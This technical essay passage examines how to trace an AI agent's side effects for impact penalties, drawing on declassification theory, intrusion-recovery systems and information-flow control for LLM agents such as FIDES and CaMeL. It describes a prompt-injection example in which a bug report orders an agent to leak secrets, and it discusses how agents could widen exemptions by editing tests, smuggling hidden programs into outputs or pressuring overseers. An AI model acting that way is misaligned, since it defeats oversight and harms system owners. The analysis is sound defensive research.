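|---|---|---|
| What | A shop may log four digits of a card number | Clear an output file's mark if only its network address has changed |
| Who | Only the owner may release the data | Only the administrator may clear marks |
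| Where | Only designated statements in the program may release data | Clear marks only when the build writes to its output folder |
| When | A buyer receives the data after paying | Clear marks only after the outputs pass their tests |

Sabelfeld and Sands gave the "what" dimension an exact form. Suppose a program may reveal whether a secret number is odd or even, and nothing else. It obeys the rule if any two secrets m and n satisfy this condition:

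if m mod 2 = n mod 2, then output(m) = output(n)

The same form works for an agent that may change only a network address. Any two edits that insert the same address must leave everything else on the server the same. An edit that also inserts a hidden program fails this test. Self-replicating paint fails a similar test against ordinary paint of the same colour, but the designer has to supply the ordinary paint job for comparison. FIDES, a system for language-model agents, uses a simpler "what" rule that releases only values of restricted types, such as yes or no.

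A rule that covers one dimension can leave another unrestricted. If the shop's rule doesn't specify who chooses the four digits, an attacker can request different digits with each purchase and collect the whole card number. Similarly, an agent with permission to change 20 bytes a night could assemble a large program over many nights.

Sabelfeld and Sands also proposed non-occlusion, the principle that a permitted release must not hide other leaks. Whole-file labels make this principle hard to satisfy. When the tracker clears a file's mark because the agent corrected an address, it also clears the mark for anything else the agent put in that file.

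### Clearing marks on the server

The choice of place greatly affects the count. Suppose the morning after the build, an installer reads the 60 output files and writes 200 more, and a monitor reads the log and writes 10 reports. The repair still earns 1 point, and λ is 0.01.

| Where the tracker clears the mark | Marked after the build | Marked by noon | Penalty | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
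| Nowhere | 62 | 272 | 2.72 | −1.72 |
| At the log | 61 | 261 | 2.61 | −1.61 |
| At the build output | 2 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Clearing the mark at the build output exempts the outputs and everything the installer makes from them, which makes the repair worthwhile. But the count would still be 12 if the agent had added a hidden program that the build copied into all 60 outputs, which is the same problem as the self-replicating paint.

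Adding the "what" rule would catch the hidden program. The tracker would compare each output with the previous night's version and clear the output's mark only if the two were identical or differed only in the address. The outputs with the hidden program would keep their marks and pass them to the installed files, for a total of 272. But if a developer changed the source code on the same day, the agent would lose the exemption through no fault of its own.

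A "when" rule would also require the designer to postpone the count until the tests had finished. Otherwise the penalty applies when an object is first marked, so clearing the mark after a successful test comes too late.

### Keeping the exemption out of the agent's control

An agent that can influence an exemption has a reason to widen it. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, studied the corresponding problem for secrets. They call declassification robust if an attacker can affect neither what information the system releases nor whether it releases any. Their example is a one-line program:

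```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Here z is secret and y is public. An attacker who can change x controls whether the release happens, and one who can change z, perhaps by having another secret copied there, controls what is released.

A footprint tracker can't fully meet this standard. The agent wrote the repair, so it affects both the contents of the files whose marks the tracker clears and whether the tests of that repair pass. Myers and colleagues found strict robustness too restrictive for many security systems as well, and defined a weaker form, qualified robustness, which lets the programmer endorse particular untrusted values and allow them a limited influence on the release.

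On the server, the administrator could endorse the test result and require everything else the exemption depends on, including the test program and the list of exempt files, to be unmarked. The agent could then obtain the exemption only by producing outputs that pass. If it edited the tests, they would be marked and the exemption would not apply.

This does not stop the agent from influencing the person who writes the list of exemptions. *Low impact* warns that an agent planning across several tasks may try to get its programmers to exempt more consequences.

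### Whitelisting kinds of change

*Worrying about the Vase* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2018) proposes an impact penalty with built-in exemptions. The designer whitelists a few kinds of change, and the agent is penalized for all others. The agent divides the world into objects and estimates how likely each object is to belong to each class. The penalty is proportional to how much probability moves from one class to another through changes that aren't whitelisted. If an object goes from 95% likely to be a vase to 5%, with the difference moving to "shards", the penalty is proportional to 0.9. The agent can learn the whitelist from examples of acceptable changes, such as videos.

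The whitelist specifies the direction of each permitted change, so it can allow an agent to turn shards into a vase without allowing the reverse. Turner tested the method in 100 randomly generated gridworlds. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent with a whitelist finished every level without a side effect, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases.

In the pink car example, the designer would whitelist the change from a car of any colour to a pink car. People who notice the colour remain people, so they add no penalty. Machines that turned trees into more paint would add a penalty, because that change is not on the list.

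The method works less well on computers. Turner acknowledged that it would not penalize an agent for passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive, because the object is still a hard drive afterward. It also would not penalize an agent for overwriting a password file, because the result is still a file. The designer would need classes that describe contents, such as "working build script" and "broken build script", and software that could tell them apart.

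Generalizing from examples is also risky. A commenter on the post pointed out that examples won't show every permitted change of tile colour, so the agent has to make inferences, such as that it may paint blue tiles red because it may paint red tiles blue. But an agent that controls traffic lights might then infer that it may change a light from green to red because it may change one from red to green.

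Even when the list includes the intended change, it can omit that change's consequences. If the list allows an agent to cure sick people, the people it cures will later break things, and the list does not exempt that damage. Turner wrote that if the penalty covers what other people do, the agent might cure its patients and then put them in stasis. He regarded this clinginess as the main unsolved problem.

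### Counting only some causal paths

Whitelisting exempts a kind of change wherever it occurs. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead selects the causal routes by which an action may earn reward. It calls a part of the environment, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. The agent's objective excludes any reward an action earns through the delicate part.

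In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way takes time and earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent could push the person into a river. Treating a whole plan as one action gives a graph with three nodes:

```
A (agent's plan) → U (reward)
A (agent's plan) → Z (person's position) → U (reward)
```

The calculation has three steps:

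1. Choose a default plan ā, here standing still, and work out the value Z would then have. The person stays on the path.
2. For each candidate plan a, calculate the reward as if the agent carried out a but Z kept its default value.
3. Subtract the reward from the default plan.

As a formula:

path-specific effect of a = U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā))

The ordinary total effect would use Z(a) in the first term, so the reward would include what the agent gained by moving the person.

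| Plan | Total effect | Path-specific effect |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Push the person into the river, then take the short way | 10 | 0 |

The agent therefore takes the long way. If the person had already fallen into the river for some other reason, the default value of Z would be "river", and the agent would take the short way.

This removes the agent's reason to use the person's position as a means, but adds no penalty for changing it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues saw the consequences in a simulated recommendation system, where they treated users' preferences as delicate. Their method slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Preferences still drifted because simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

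The same calculation could exempt part of a footprint. On the server, an engineer would replace the reward U with the number of files that differ from the default, and hold the 60 outputs at the contents they would have had without the edit. The installer would then write the same 200 files, and at most 12 files would differ, namely the script, the log and any reports that quote the log. Clearing the mark at the build output gave the same number, but the path calculation also requires a baseline and a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify these effects when they extend over more than one time step.

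In the car example, the designer would draw one path from the paint through its colour to the people who see it, and another through the paint's ability to copy itself. The penalty would leave out only the first path. But to draw the second, the designer has to know that paint might replicate, or at least give the paint's other properties a node of their own. Farquhar and colleagues think it is hard to divide real settings into suitable variables.

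### Do exemptions bring human values back?

If an agent paints cars pink with self-replicating paint, people will notice the cars and the paint will spread. These effects differ in that people accept the first and dislike the second. *Low impact* objects that a measure needing this distinction loses the simplicity that made it attractive. Farquhar and colleagues likewise call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision. The objection matters because an impact penalty is meant to protect against badly specified goals. If designers make the same mistake in the exemptions, the penalty will fail along with the goals.

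The usual reply is that a short list of exempt effects is much easier to write than a full account of human values. *Low impact* itself suggests that a task may have only a few further effects worth exempting. An agent curing cancer, for example, should be allowed to make people feel healthier and to leave more of them alive and using resources. The agent could then minimize its other effects, or report the largest of them to an operator before acting.

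Recent security research supports the idea that auditors can concentrate on a short list of exemptions. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof about programs that pass an information-flow check but contain exemptions, in the form of explicit declassification and endorsement statements. It shows that any attack on such a program is equivalent to one by a weaker attacker who can interfere only at those statements. The proof covers a small programming language without probability, and an auditor still has to judge whether each exemption is wise.

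An incomplete whitelist can be dangerous because the agent may suppress a consequence that was not exempted, as when it obscures people's vision or cancels the build. Turner argued that an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities but not to unsafe behaviour, which is true if the agent responds to a missing exemption by doing less.

Penalties that target only harm can also discourage wanted behaviour. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm an absent team. In cases designed as traps, a penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the share of requests that agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

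How well the reply works depends on the task. A maintenance agent that repairs build scripts has a few intended effects, which an administrator can list and check. Another commenter on Turner's post gave the example of an agent told to make money, which should be allowed to invent and sell useful gadgets but not to sell ones that catch fire or to run a Ponzi scheme. The commenter argued that such a task requires a detailed model of the user's values, which would make a separate penalty on side effects unnecessary. Turner answered that designers would still want the penalty as a backup, because they may not know whether the agent's values are right. But the list of exemptions for that task would have to contain many of the same judgments as the model that the penalty was meant to back up.

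## What happened when whole footprints were traced in real computers?

Security engineers already trace everything one party did to a computer so that they can undo it. Restoring a backup after a break-in erases everybody else's work since the backup. Intrusion recovery systems instead try to undo only what the intruder's actions affected, so they have to work out something close to a marked set. Marking too much destroys legitimate work, and marking too little can leave a back door open.

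### Following a log of system calls

Programs make system calls when they need the operating system to open a file, start a process or use the network. A recovery system logs these calls and turns the log into a dependency graph. The nodes are files, processes and network connections. An arrow runs from a file to each process that reads it, from a process to each file it writes, and from a process to each process it starts. These are nearly the same rules as in the process-level tracker described earlier, but an analyst can apply them after the fact, starting from any event in the log. Suppose the log contains five events:

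```
09:00  editor reads settings
09:05  agent writes settings
09:10  monitor reads settings
09:15  monitor writes report
09:20  editor writes notes
```

If we follow the arrows forwards from the agent, we mark the settings, the monitor and the report. The notes stay unmarked because the editor read the settings before the agent changed them. An analyst who starts from a suspicious report can follow the same arrows backwards to the agent.

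BackTracker, an early tool of this kind, works backwards from a symptom to find how an intruder got in. It inspired the analysis in Taser, a recovery system that Goel, Po and colleagues (2005) described in *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System*. Taser searches backwards, and an administrator picks the source of the attack from the results. Taser then searches forwards, marks the objects the attack affected, and restores them by replaying only the legitimate operations on them.

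A footprint measure needs only the forward search, because the source is already known. But false arrows do more damage in a forward search than in a backward one. An extra branch in a backward search gives the administrator more to read, while one in a forward search can cause a recovery system to delete a user's files or increase the agent's penalty.

### Which reads should count?

Goel and colleagues found that applying every rule marked too many legitimate objects, so they added policies that let Taser ignore some rules. They tested Taser in six scenarios, four attacks and two administrators' mistakes, on a server that ran a photo-album website, with simulated users adding activity for about a week. They identified by hand the roughly 1,800 changes Taser should have reverted and compared these with the results of each policy.

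The table adds up the errors over the six scenarios when recovery began a week after each incident.

| Policy | Legitimate changes reverted | Harmful changes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Revert everything since the incident | 26,654 | 0 |
| Ignore signals and messages between processes | 23 | 0 |
| Also ignore reads of file names and attributes | 11 | 2 |
| Also ignore reads of file contents | 0 | 6 |

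The last policy still marks whatever a marked process starts or writes, and any process that runs a marked file. In the server example, it would mark the 62 files from the nightly build, because the build runs the edited script. It would not mark the 200 files the installer writes after reading the build's outputs, unless the installer also ran one of those outputs.

The low error counts depended on manual adjustments. Taser has a whitelist of files that can receive marks but not pass them on, such as login records and shell histories. In one scenario, the attacker added an account to the password file. Every later login read that file, so the stricter policies marked every later session. Goel and colleagues added the password files to the whitelist and reran the analysis. This removed most false marks, but two policies then missed the attacker's second login and the two pictures downloaded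 during it. For the photo album, they had to whitelist two more shared files.

The researchers recommended running all the policies and comparing the results. Changes that every policy reverts are probably harmful, and an administrator can check the rest by hand. An automatic penalty, however, has to be a single number, and nobody reviews the doubtful cases each time the agent acts.

One administrator made a mistake that a careless agent might also make, installing a media player in the wrong directory. Undoing it took 350 changes. The policy that counted reads of file names made one error: it also removed a plugin that came from elsewhere and was connected to the installer only because the administrator had later saved it in a folder the installer had created.

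Taser's logging adds little overhead. It slowed the compilation of the Linux kernel by 0.6% and reduced the throughput of a busy web server by 7.4%. Tracing and recovery together took less than five minutes after a day, but could take more than an hour after a week. *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay*, a later paper from the same group, notes that Taser works well when an attack stays within one session and has a small footprint. Many attacks span several sessions, as would the work of an agent employed for months.

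### One process that links everything

A web server may handle thousands of unrelated requests in a single process. Under the process-level rules, one marked request marks the whole process, so everything it then writes for other visitors is marked too. Security researchers call this dependency explosion.

Taser reduces it by treating a server process as a new process whenever it switches to a different network connection. In the photo-album scenario, the policy that ignored only signals and messages wrongly reverted 11 changes after a week with this splitting, and 701 without it.

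This division doesn't suit every program. A text editor may never use the network, and a web browser may receive a file in one thread and save it from another. Lee, Zhang and Xu proposed a more general method, called BEEP, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (2013). They examined 94 long-running programs and found that all of them run in loops that wait for an event and then handle it. BEEP treats each pass through such a loop as a separate unit. It also records when one unit leaves data in memory for another, as when a browser puts a file on a queue for a different thread to save.

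BEEP finds the loops, and the instructions that pass data between units, by watching a few training runs. It then modifies the program to log them. In one test, a volunteer attacked a colleague's computer while the colleague was using it, installed a back door and edited the shell's command history to hide the traces. A forward search from the break-in gave these results:

| Method | Processes | Files | Penalty for the files at λ = 0.01 (inferred) |
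|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system-call log | 348 | 512 | 5.12 |
| BEEP | 4 | 1 | 0.01 |

The explosion came from the command history file. Every shell reads this file when it starts, so tracing marked each new shell and every program the user launched from it. BEEP separated the unit that read the history from the units that launched programs, and found no data passing between them.

In a broader test, Lee and colleagues picked 100 files at random from a day's use and traced each one backwards. BEEP shrank the average graph from 188 files to 18 and from 95 processes to 7. It slowed programs by less than 1.4% and made the logs about 12% larger.

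The reduction depends on how thorough the training is. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that BEEP would probably miss a route between units that no training run had covered. For instance, if a user recalled a command that the intruder had planted in the shell history, the influence would pass through the shell's memory, and BEEP might not detect it. For a program without training, BEEP falls back to process-level labels. *MPI* describes a later method that uses program annotations instead of training runs, and reports cleaner graphs and lower overhead than BEEP's.

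Shared programs matter most for an impact penalty. Suppose an agent sends one email, and the mail server then delivers 500 messages from other people. With process-level labels, all 500 carry the agent's mark and add 5 points to its penalty. If the tracker divided the server's work into units, it would mark only the agent's own message, provided that handling one email left nothing that affected the next.

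### Labels that spread through addresses

Tracking individual instructions avoids treating a whole process as one object, but it can still spread labels through chains of stored addresses. The tainted-address policy marks any value the program looks up through a marked address. Security researchers call this pointer tainting, because a pointer is a stored address. If the value is itself an address, the policy also marks whatever the program reads through it, and so on.

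*Pointless tainting?* (2009), by Slowinska and Bos, evaluated pointer tainting as a way to catch spyware and detect memory-corruption attacks. To catch spyware such as keyloggers, the technique marks what a user types and tracks which programs receive it. The attacks it was meant to detect corrupt a program's data, such as a user's privilege level, without redirecting its instructions. Slowinska and Bos argued that pointer tainting itself creates the conditions for false alarms, and that most remedies were impractical or weakened detection. They concluded that it was fundamentally unsuitable for detecting keyloggers automatically. They thought it might have some value against memory corruption, but it would miss some attacks and would not work on the popular x86 processors.

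*Tainting is not pointless* (2010), a published rebuttal, argued that the criticism had confused the two uses, and that many of the objections applied to malware analysis but not to protection against memory corruption. Slowinska and Bos (2010) answered with *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless*, though they conceded in the subtitle that "we all see the point of tainting".

The rebuttal doesn't help a footprint measure much, because counting a footprint is like detecting a keylogger. Both require following marks through the whole system and treating every mark's arrival in a program as meaningful. A defence against memory corruption can instead check marked data at the moment a program misuses it.

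### Running the affected work again

Retro, another recovery system, checks whether the programs downstream of an attack would have behaved differently without it. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, built it for Linux. During normal use, it takes periodic snapshots of the file system and logs system calls with enough detail to repeat them. Once an administrator has identified the harmful action, Retro repairs the system as follows:

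1. Replace the action with a harmless one, such as writing zero bytes, and restore the files it changed.
2. Find the next logged operation that used one of those files.
3. If its inputs are the same as before, skip it, unless Retro needs it to rebuild a file.
4. If its inputs have changed, run it again and follow its new outputs in the same way.

Step 3 stops the spread. In Kim and colleagues' example, an intruder, Eve, adds an account to the password file, and a user, Alice, later logs in. The login program reads the altered file, so a taint tracker marks Alice's session. Retro repeats only the function that looks up Alice's entry. The function returns the same entry after Eve's account is removed, so Retro can leave the rest of the session unchanged.

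Kim and colleagues also ran four repairs with this check turned off. The difference shows how much of the spread consisted of operations whose inputs the attack had not actually changed.

| Attack | Files repaired without the check | Files repaired with it | Processes without | Processes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the administrator's password | 274 | 4 | 430 | 1 |
| Erased log entries | 40 | 40 | 60 | 59 |
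| Added an account, a back door and a corrupted script | 300 | 75 | 513 | 58 |
| Replaced the remote-login program | 303 | 303 | 530 | 530 |

The check made almost no difference for the erased log, where the affected processes belonged to the attacker's own cleaning program. It made no difference for the login program, because every later session had run the corrupted version.

Re-execution changes the basis of a footprint from production to counterfactual dependence. On the server, Retro would restore the old build script and run the build again. It would not need to rerun a program that had read only the 57 unchanged outputs, and the count would be five, as in the full second run of the night. A footprint measure would have to count only the files whose contents changed, since Retro also rebuilds files that come out the same.

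The method should also catch some effects of omission that taint tracking misses. In the earlier example, an agent deleted a lock file and a clean-up job then deleted 200 old files. Retro records that the job checked for the lock. After restoring the lock, Retro would rerun the job, which would find the lock and stop, so the repaired history would not include the 200 deletions. For the deleted alert rule, Retro would have to restore the rule, rerun the monitor, and then run the backup program that the monitor would have started.

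Dependence footprints have a different kind of false positive. Linux gives each new account a number, and Alice's number depended on whether Eve's account already existed. If Retro had simply repeated the command that created Alice's account, she would have received a different number, and Retro would have had to repeat everything she did. Kim and colleagues added a rule that tries to keep the original number. An agent that creates one harmless account could face the same problem. If Alice later made 300 files, all 300 would count as changed in a strict comparison because their owner number was different, and the agent would lose 3 points for a difference that doesn't matter.

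Kim and colleagues reported that Retro correctly repaired all six scenarios from the Taser paper, two of them with a user's help, while each of the four Taser policies they compared made errors in at least one. Across all ten attacks they tried, six repairs needed no help, two needed a person to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo work by hand.

Retro's logging has much higher overhead than Taser's. On one processor core, compiling the Linux kernel took 557 seconds instead of 295, though a second core reduced this to 351. A website for submitting conference papers ran 35% slower and produced 4 gigabytes of logs a day. Heavier workloads produced 100 to 150 gigabytes a day, enough to fill a 2-terabyte disk in about two weeks. Once Retro deletes old logs, it can no longer undo the actions they recorded.

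### Effects that recovery cannot reach

Retro would be harder to use on an AI agent than on most intruders. Kim and colleagues assumed that administrators would quickly notice any intrusion with wide effects, because otherwise Retro would have to repeat much of the system's work. A maintenance agent has wide effects in its normal work. Retro can also restart a process only from its beginning, so rerunning a monitor that has been running for months may be hard. If the designer removes only one of an agent's commands, the agent's later commands may depend on what it read after that one. Retro would then have to rerun the language model, which might produce different commands even if its inputs had barely changed.

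Retro's recovery is also limited to the computer it runs on. It cannot repeat an exchange with a remote machine that has since changed or disappeared. When it had to replace the corrupted login program, it prompted the administrator to redo each remote session by hand, which Kim and colleagues admitted would be impractical on a real system. If a repair changes what a user would have seen on the screen, Retro emails the user a list of the differences, since it cannot undo what the user has already read. *Agent-Diff*, the benchmark that compares snapshots of services such as Slack, avoids these problems by giving the agent an isolated copy of each service, but a deployed agent uses the real services.

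Penalizing an effect is easier here than recovering from it, because the effect only has to be counted, not reversed. Retro records network traffic and flags outgoing messages that would have been different without the harmful action. A designer could penalize the agent for each flagged message, although the count would leave out whatever the recipients did next.

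## How do LLM agents with information-flow control work, and what does it cost them?

Some language-model agents already use information-flow labels while they work. The labels record how the outside world influenced the agent, and they are meant to stop attackers from taking over the agent through the text it reads. A footprint records influence in the other direction, from the agent to the world, but many of the same methods could be used to measure it. Tests of these agents also show how many tasks go unfinished when software acts on the labels.

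### The agent loop

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading an email or writing a file. It proposes a call to one of these tools, and ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the whole conversation and either proposes another call or answers the user.

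The model can't reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions inside a tool's result, since both reach it as text. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines as planting malicious instructions in something the agent will retrieve, such as a web page or a document.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report that ends with a fake system message telling the agent to read `.env`, a file of secret settings, and post the contents as a public comment. Developers can warn the model to ignore such instructions, but this only makes the attack less likely to succeed.

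### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2025, attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is either public or secret, or else a list of the people who may read the data.

The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both:

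trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

public ⊔ secret = secret

{Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The last line comes from an example in Microsoft's *Information-flow control*. Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so the software stops it from replying to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the join would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

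Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. One common policy allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if nothing untrusted influenced it. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it. After the call, FIDES applies this rule:

label of everything the tool returns or may have written = label of the call ⊔ labels of its arguments ⊔ labels of the data it may have read

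If a trusted call combines a trusted price list and an untrusted email into a report, the report is therefore untrusted.

The model's own output needs a label too, and it is hard to tell which parts of a conversation influenced a given sentence. FIDES cautiously assumes that all of them did, and labels the output with the join of the labels on everything the model has read. This is safe, but a single untrusted email makes every later proposal untrusted, and the agent can then take no consequential action.

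### Keeping data out of the conversation

FIDES avoids much of this problem by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the conversation, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool. If a user asks the model to forward three emails to a colleague, it can do so without reading them, so the conversation stays trusted.

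If the user wants a summary instead, a second, quarantined language model reads the emails, and its answer goes into another variable. Instructions in an email could still make this model write an empty summary, but they couldn't make it call a tool, because it has none.

Some tasks require the planning model to learn something about the hidden text. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if it finds one:

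1. The agent reads the emails into a variable.
2. The quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request. The software restricts its answer to yes or no.
3. The planning model looks at the answer, which is yes.
4. The quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool.

Only one bit of untrusted information has reached the planning model. An attacker may be able to make that bit wrong, but can't fit an instruction into it. FIDES also records the answer's type in the label, so a policy can permit an action after an untrusted yes or no and forbid it after untrusted free text. But the label doesn't show how many bits the model has received. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so an agent that asks twenty such questions ends up with the same label as an agent that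 asks one.

### Explicit secrecy

The formal guarantee behind FIDES is explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Take one fixed sequence of tool calls, and let g(d) be the contents of the data store after the tools have carried out that sequence, starting from contents d. Writing low(·) for the public part of the store, explicit secrecy requires:

if low(d₁) = low(d₂), then low(g(d₁)) = low(g(d₂))

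This resembles the condition for noninterference, except that the sequence of calls is the same on both sides. Noninterference also covers cases where a different secret would have led the agent to make different calls.

Suppose an agent reads a confidential file that states whether a company will close an office, and books a public meeting room only if the answer is yes. The booking is the same every time the agent makes it, so explicit secrecy holds. But anyone who sees the booking can work out what the file says. This is an implicit flow in which the branch is in the agent's decision rather than in a program.

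The FIDES paper treats noninterference as too restrictive for a useful agent. Under noninterference, once an agent had called a tool that may read secret data, it could essentially no longer call any tool that may write public data. FIDES therefore settles for a weaker guarantee, and the paper notes that TaintDroid and web browsers make the same compromise. The compromise is a bigger problem for measuring a footprint, because it leaves out cases like the deleted alert rule, where the agent's choice determines whether another program acts.

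### What the checks cost

The FIDES paper tests its system on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. It compares the system with a basic agent that puts every tool result straight into the conversation. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when not under attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
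|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The researchers' main result is that FIDES completed 8% more tasks (8 percentage points) than the basic agent when both were subject to the checks. Compared with a basic agent without checks, its completion rate was 34 points lower, or 30 if every task counts equally.

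The checks stopped every attack on both agents, after the researchers set aside a few cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Without the checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES.

A better model reduced the loss in completed tasks. With o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, FIDES beat the basic agent by 16 points when both had checks. With the checks off, its completion rate was only 6.3 points below the basic agent's, compared with 23.7 points below with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's trouble with variables therefore caused much of the original loss. In one Slack task, for example, GPT-4o asked for a list of channels although the user had already named the channel, and the untrusted list then restricted what the agent could do.

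Other failures are intentional, and a better model can't remove them. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

Labels also don't ensure sound decisions. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could see the amounts and dates, which were trusted, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. It decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without looking at the descriptions. The policy allowed this because the agent had read nothing untrusted.

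Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argued in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons make agents without labels look better than they should. The comparisons use an unprotected agent that never asks for approval as the standard, but commercial agents often ask the user before any consequential action. They therefore counted only the tasks that an agent completed without approval. With o3-mini, an agent that asks before every consequential action completed 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks this way. Adding labels, so that it asked only when a check failed, raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%.

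Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It gives the model the policies so that the model can plan around them, and lets it ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

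### Plans written in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses two models but fixes the plan earlier. A privileged model writes a program from the user's request alone, before any tool returns data. An interpreter then runs the program, and a quarantined model handles untrusted text. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and every tool has its own policy for checking that record.

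CaMeL differs from FIDES mainly in that its planning model never sees what the tools return. A FIDES agent can choose to reveal a variable and accept the resulting restrictions, but a CaMeL agent has to keep to its original program.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defences, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". Kolluri and colleagues, however, put the loss for systems such as CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30% of tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes using a restricted form of Python for the programs, partly because errors can redirect a Python program in ways that are hard to analyse beforehand.

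*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) replaces Python with a small planning language that has only six kinds of step. A checker examines the whole plan before any tool runs. When a plan branches on an untrusted value, every step in both branches becomes untrusted, so the checker covers implicit flows that FIDES leaves out.

These strict label checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed with the small model GPT-5.4 nano from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checker rejected about half of all plans, usually because they would have passed data from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as an argument. The measured gain in security was small because writing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all attacks. Of 949 attacks, 4 succeeded without the checks and none with them. Girrens and Wang acknowledged that the benchmark hardly tests delayed attacks, such as an invoice that supplies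 a false account number for a later payment.

If labels can only become more restrictive, an agent eventually has nothing it is allowed to do. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting an agent read untrusted material in a temporary branch of its work. The branch takes on the restrictive label and returns only an answer in a fixed format, while the main conversation keeps its old label. When a check fails, the system searches for a permitted way to continue, such as asking an authority to approve that one call. The agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. These rates aren't directly comparable with the AgentDojo results because they come from different benchmarks.

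### Deployment

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In the bug-report example, the agent may still read the `.env` file, but the contents are private and the comment tool accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the comment, or asks the user first if the developer has chosen that option. Microsoft listed the cautious labelling as a limitation because once an untrusted bug report enters the conversation, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the report.

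Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add labels to the server through which agents use the site. The server labels material from public repositories as untrusted and public, and material from private ones as trusted and private. GitHub's command-line coding agent has an experimental setting that enforces policies based on these labels, though only for some tools.

These releases make SC Media's 2026 article *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* partly out of date. It reported that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the two-model design, but Agent Framework now includes the two-model design. The feature is still experimental and, according to Microsoft's documentation, available only in Python.

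### What carries over to a footprint

The labels themselves carry over easily. The FIDES paper mentions an integrity label that lists everyone who may have contributed to a piece of data, and joining labels combines their lists. If the agent is one of the possible contributors, its marked set is every object whose list includes the agent.

The rule for tool calls also applies here, but the count depends on what each tool "may have written". The table applies the rule to the server with 1,000 files, where the agent repairs the build script, and its counts are inferences.

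| How the agent works | Files its tools may write | Marked | Penalty at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the script with a tool limited to that file, and the build runs overnight | The script | 1 | 0.01 |
| Edits the script the same way, then starts the build with a dedicated tool | The script, 60 outputs and the log | 62 | 0.62 |
| Edits the script through a command line with access to everything | All files | 1,000 | 10 |

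The first count is too low because the nightly build runs outside the agent's loop, where FIDES tracks nothing. An engineer would need a tracker in the operating system to follow the mark from the script to the outputs. The tracker would also correct the third count by recording which files the command changed.

Software that checks each tool call before it runs could also estimate how much the call would add to a penalty, since the check already identifies the tool and what it may write. Agent Framework has a mode that spreads labels without blocking any calls, which is close to what a penalty requires.

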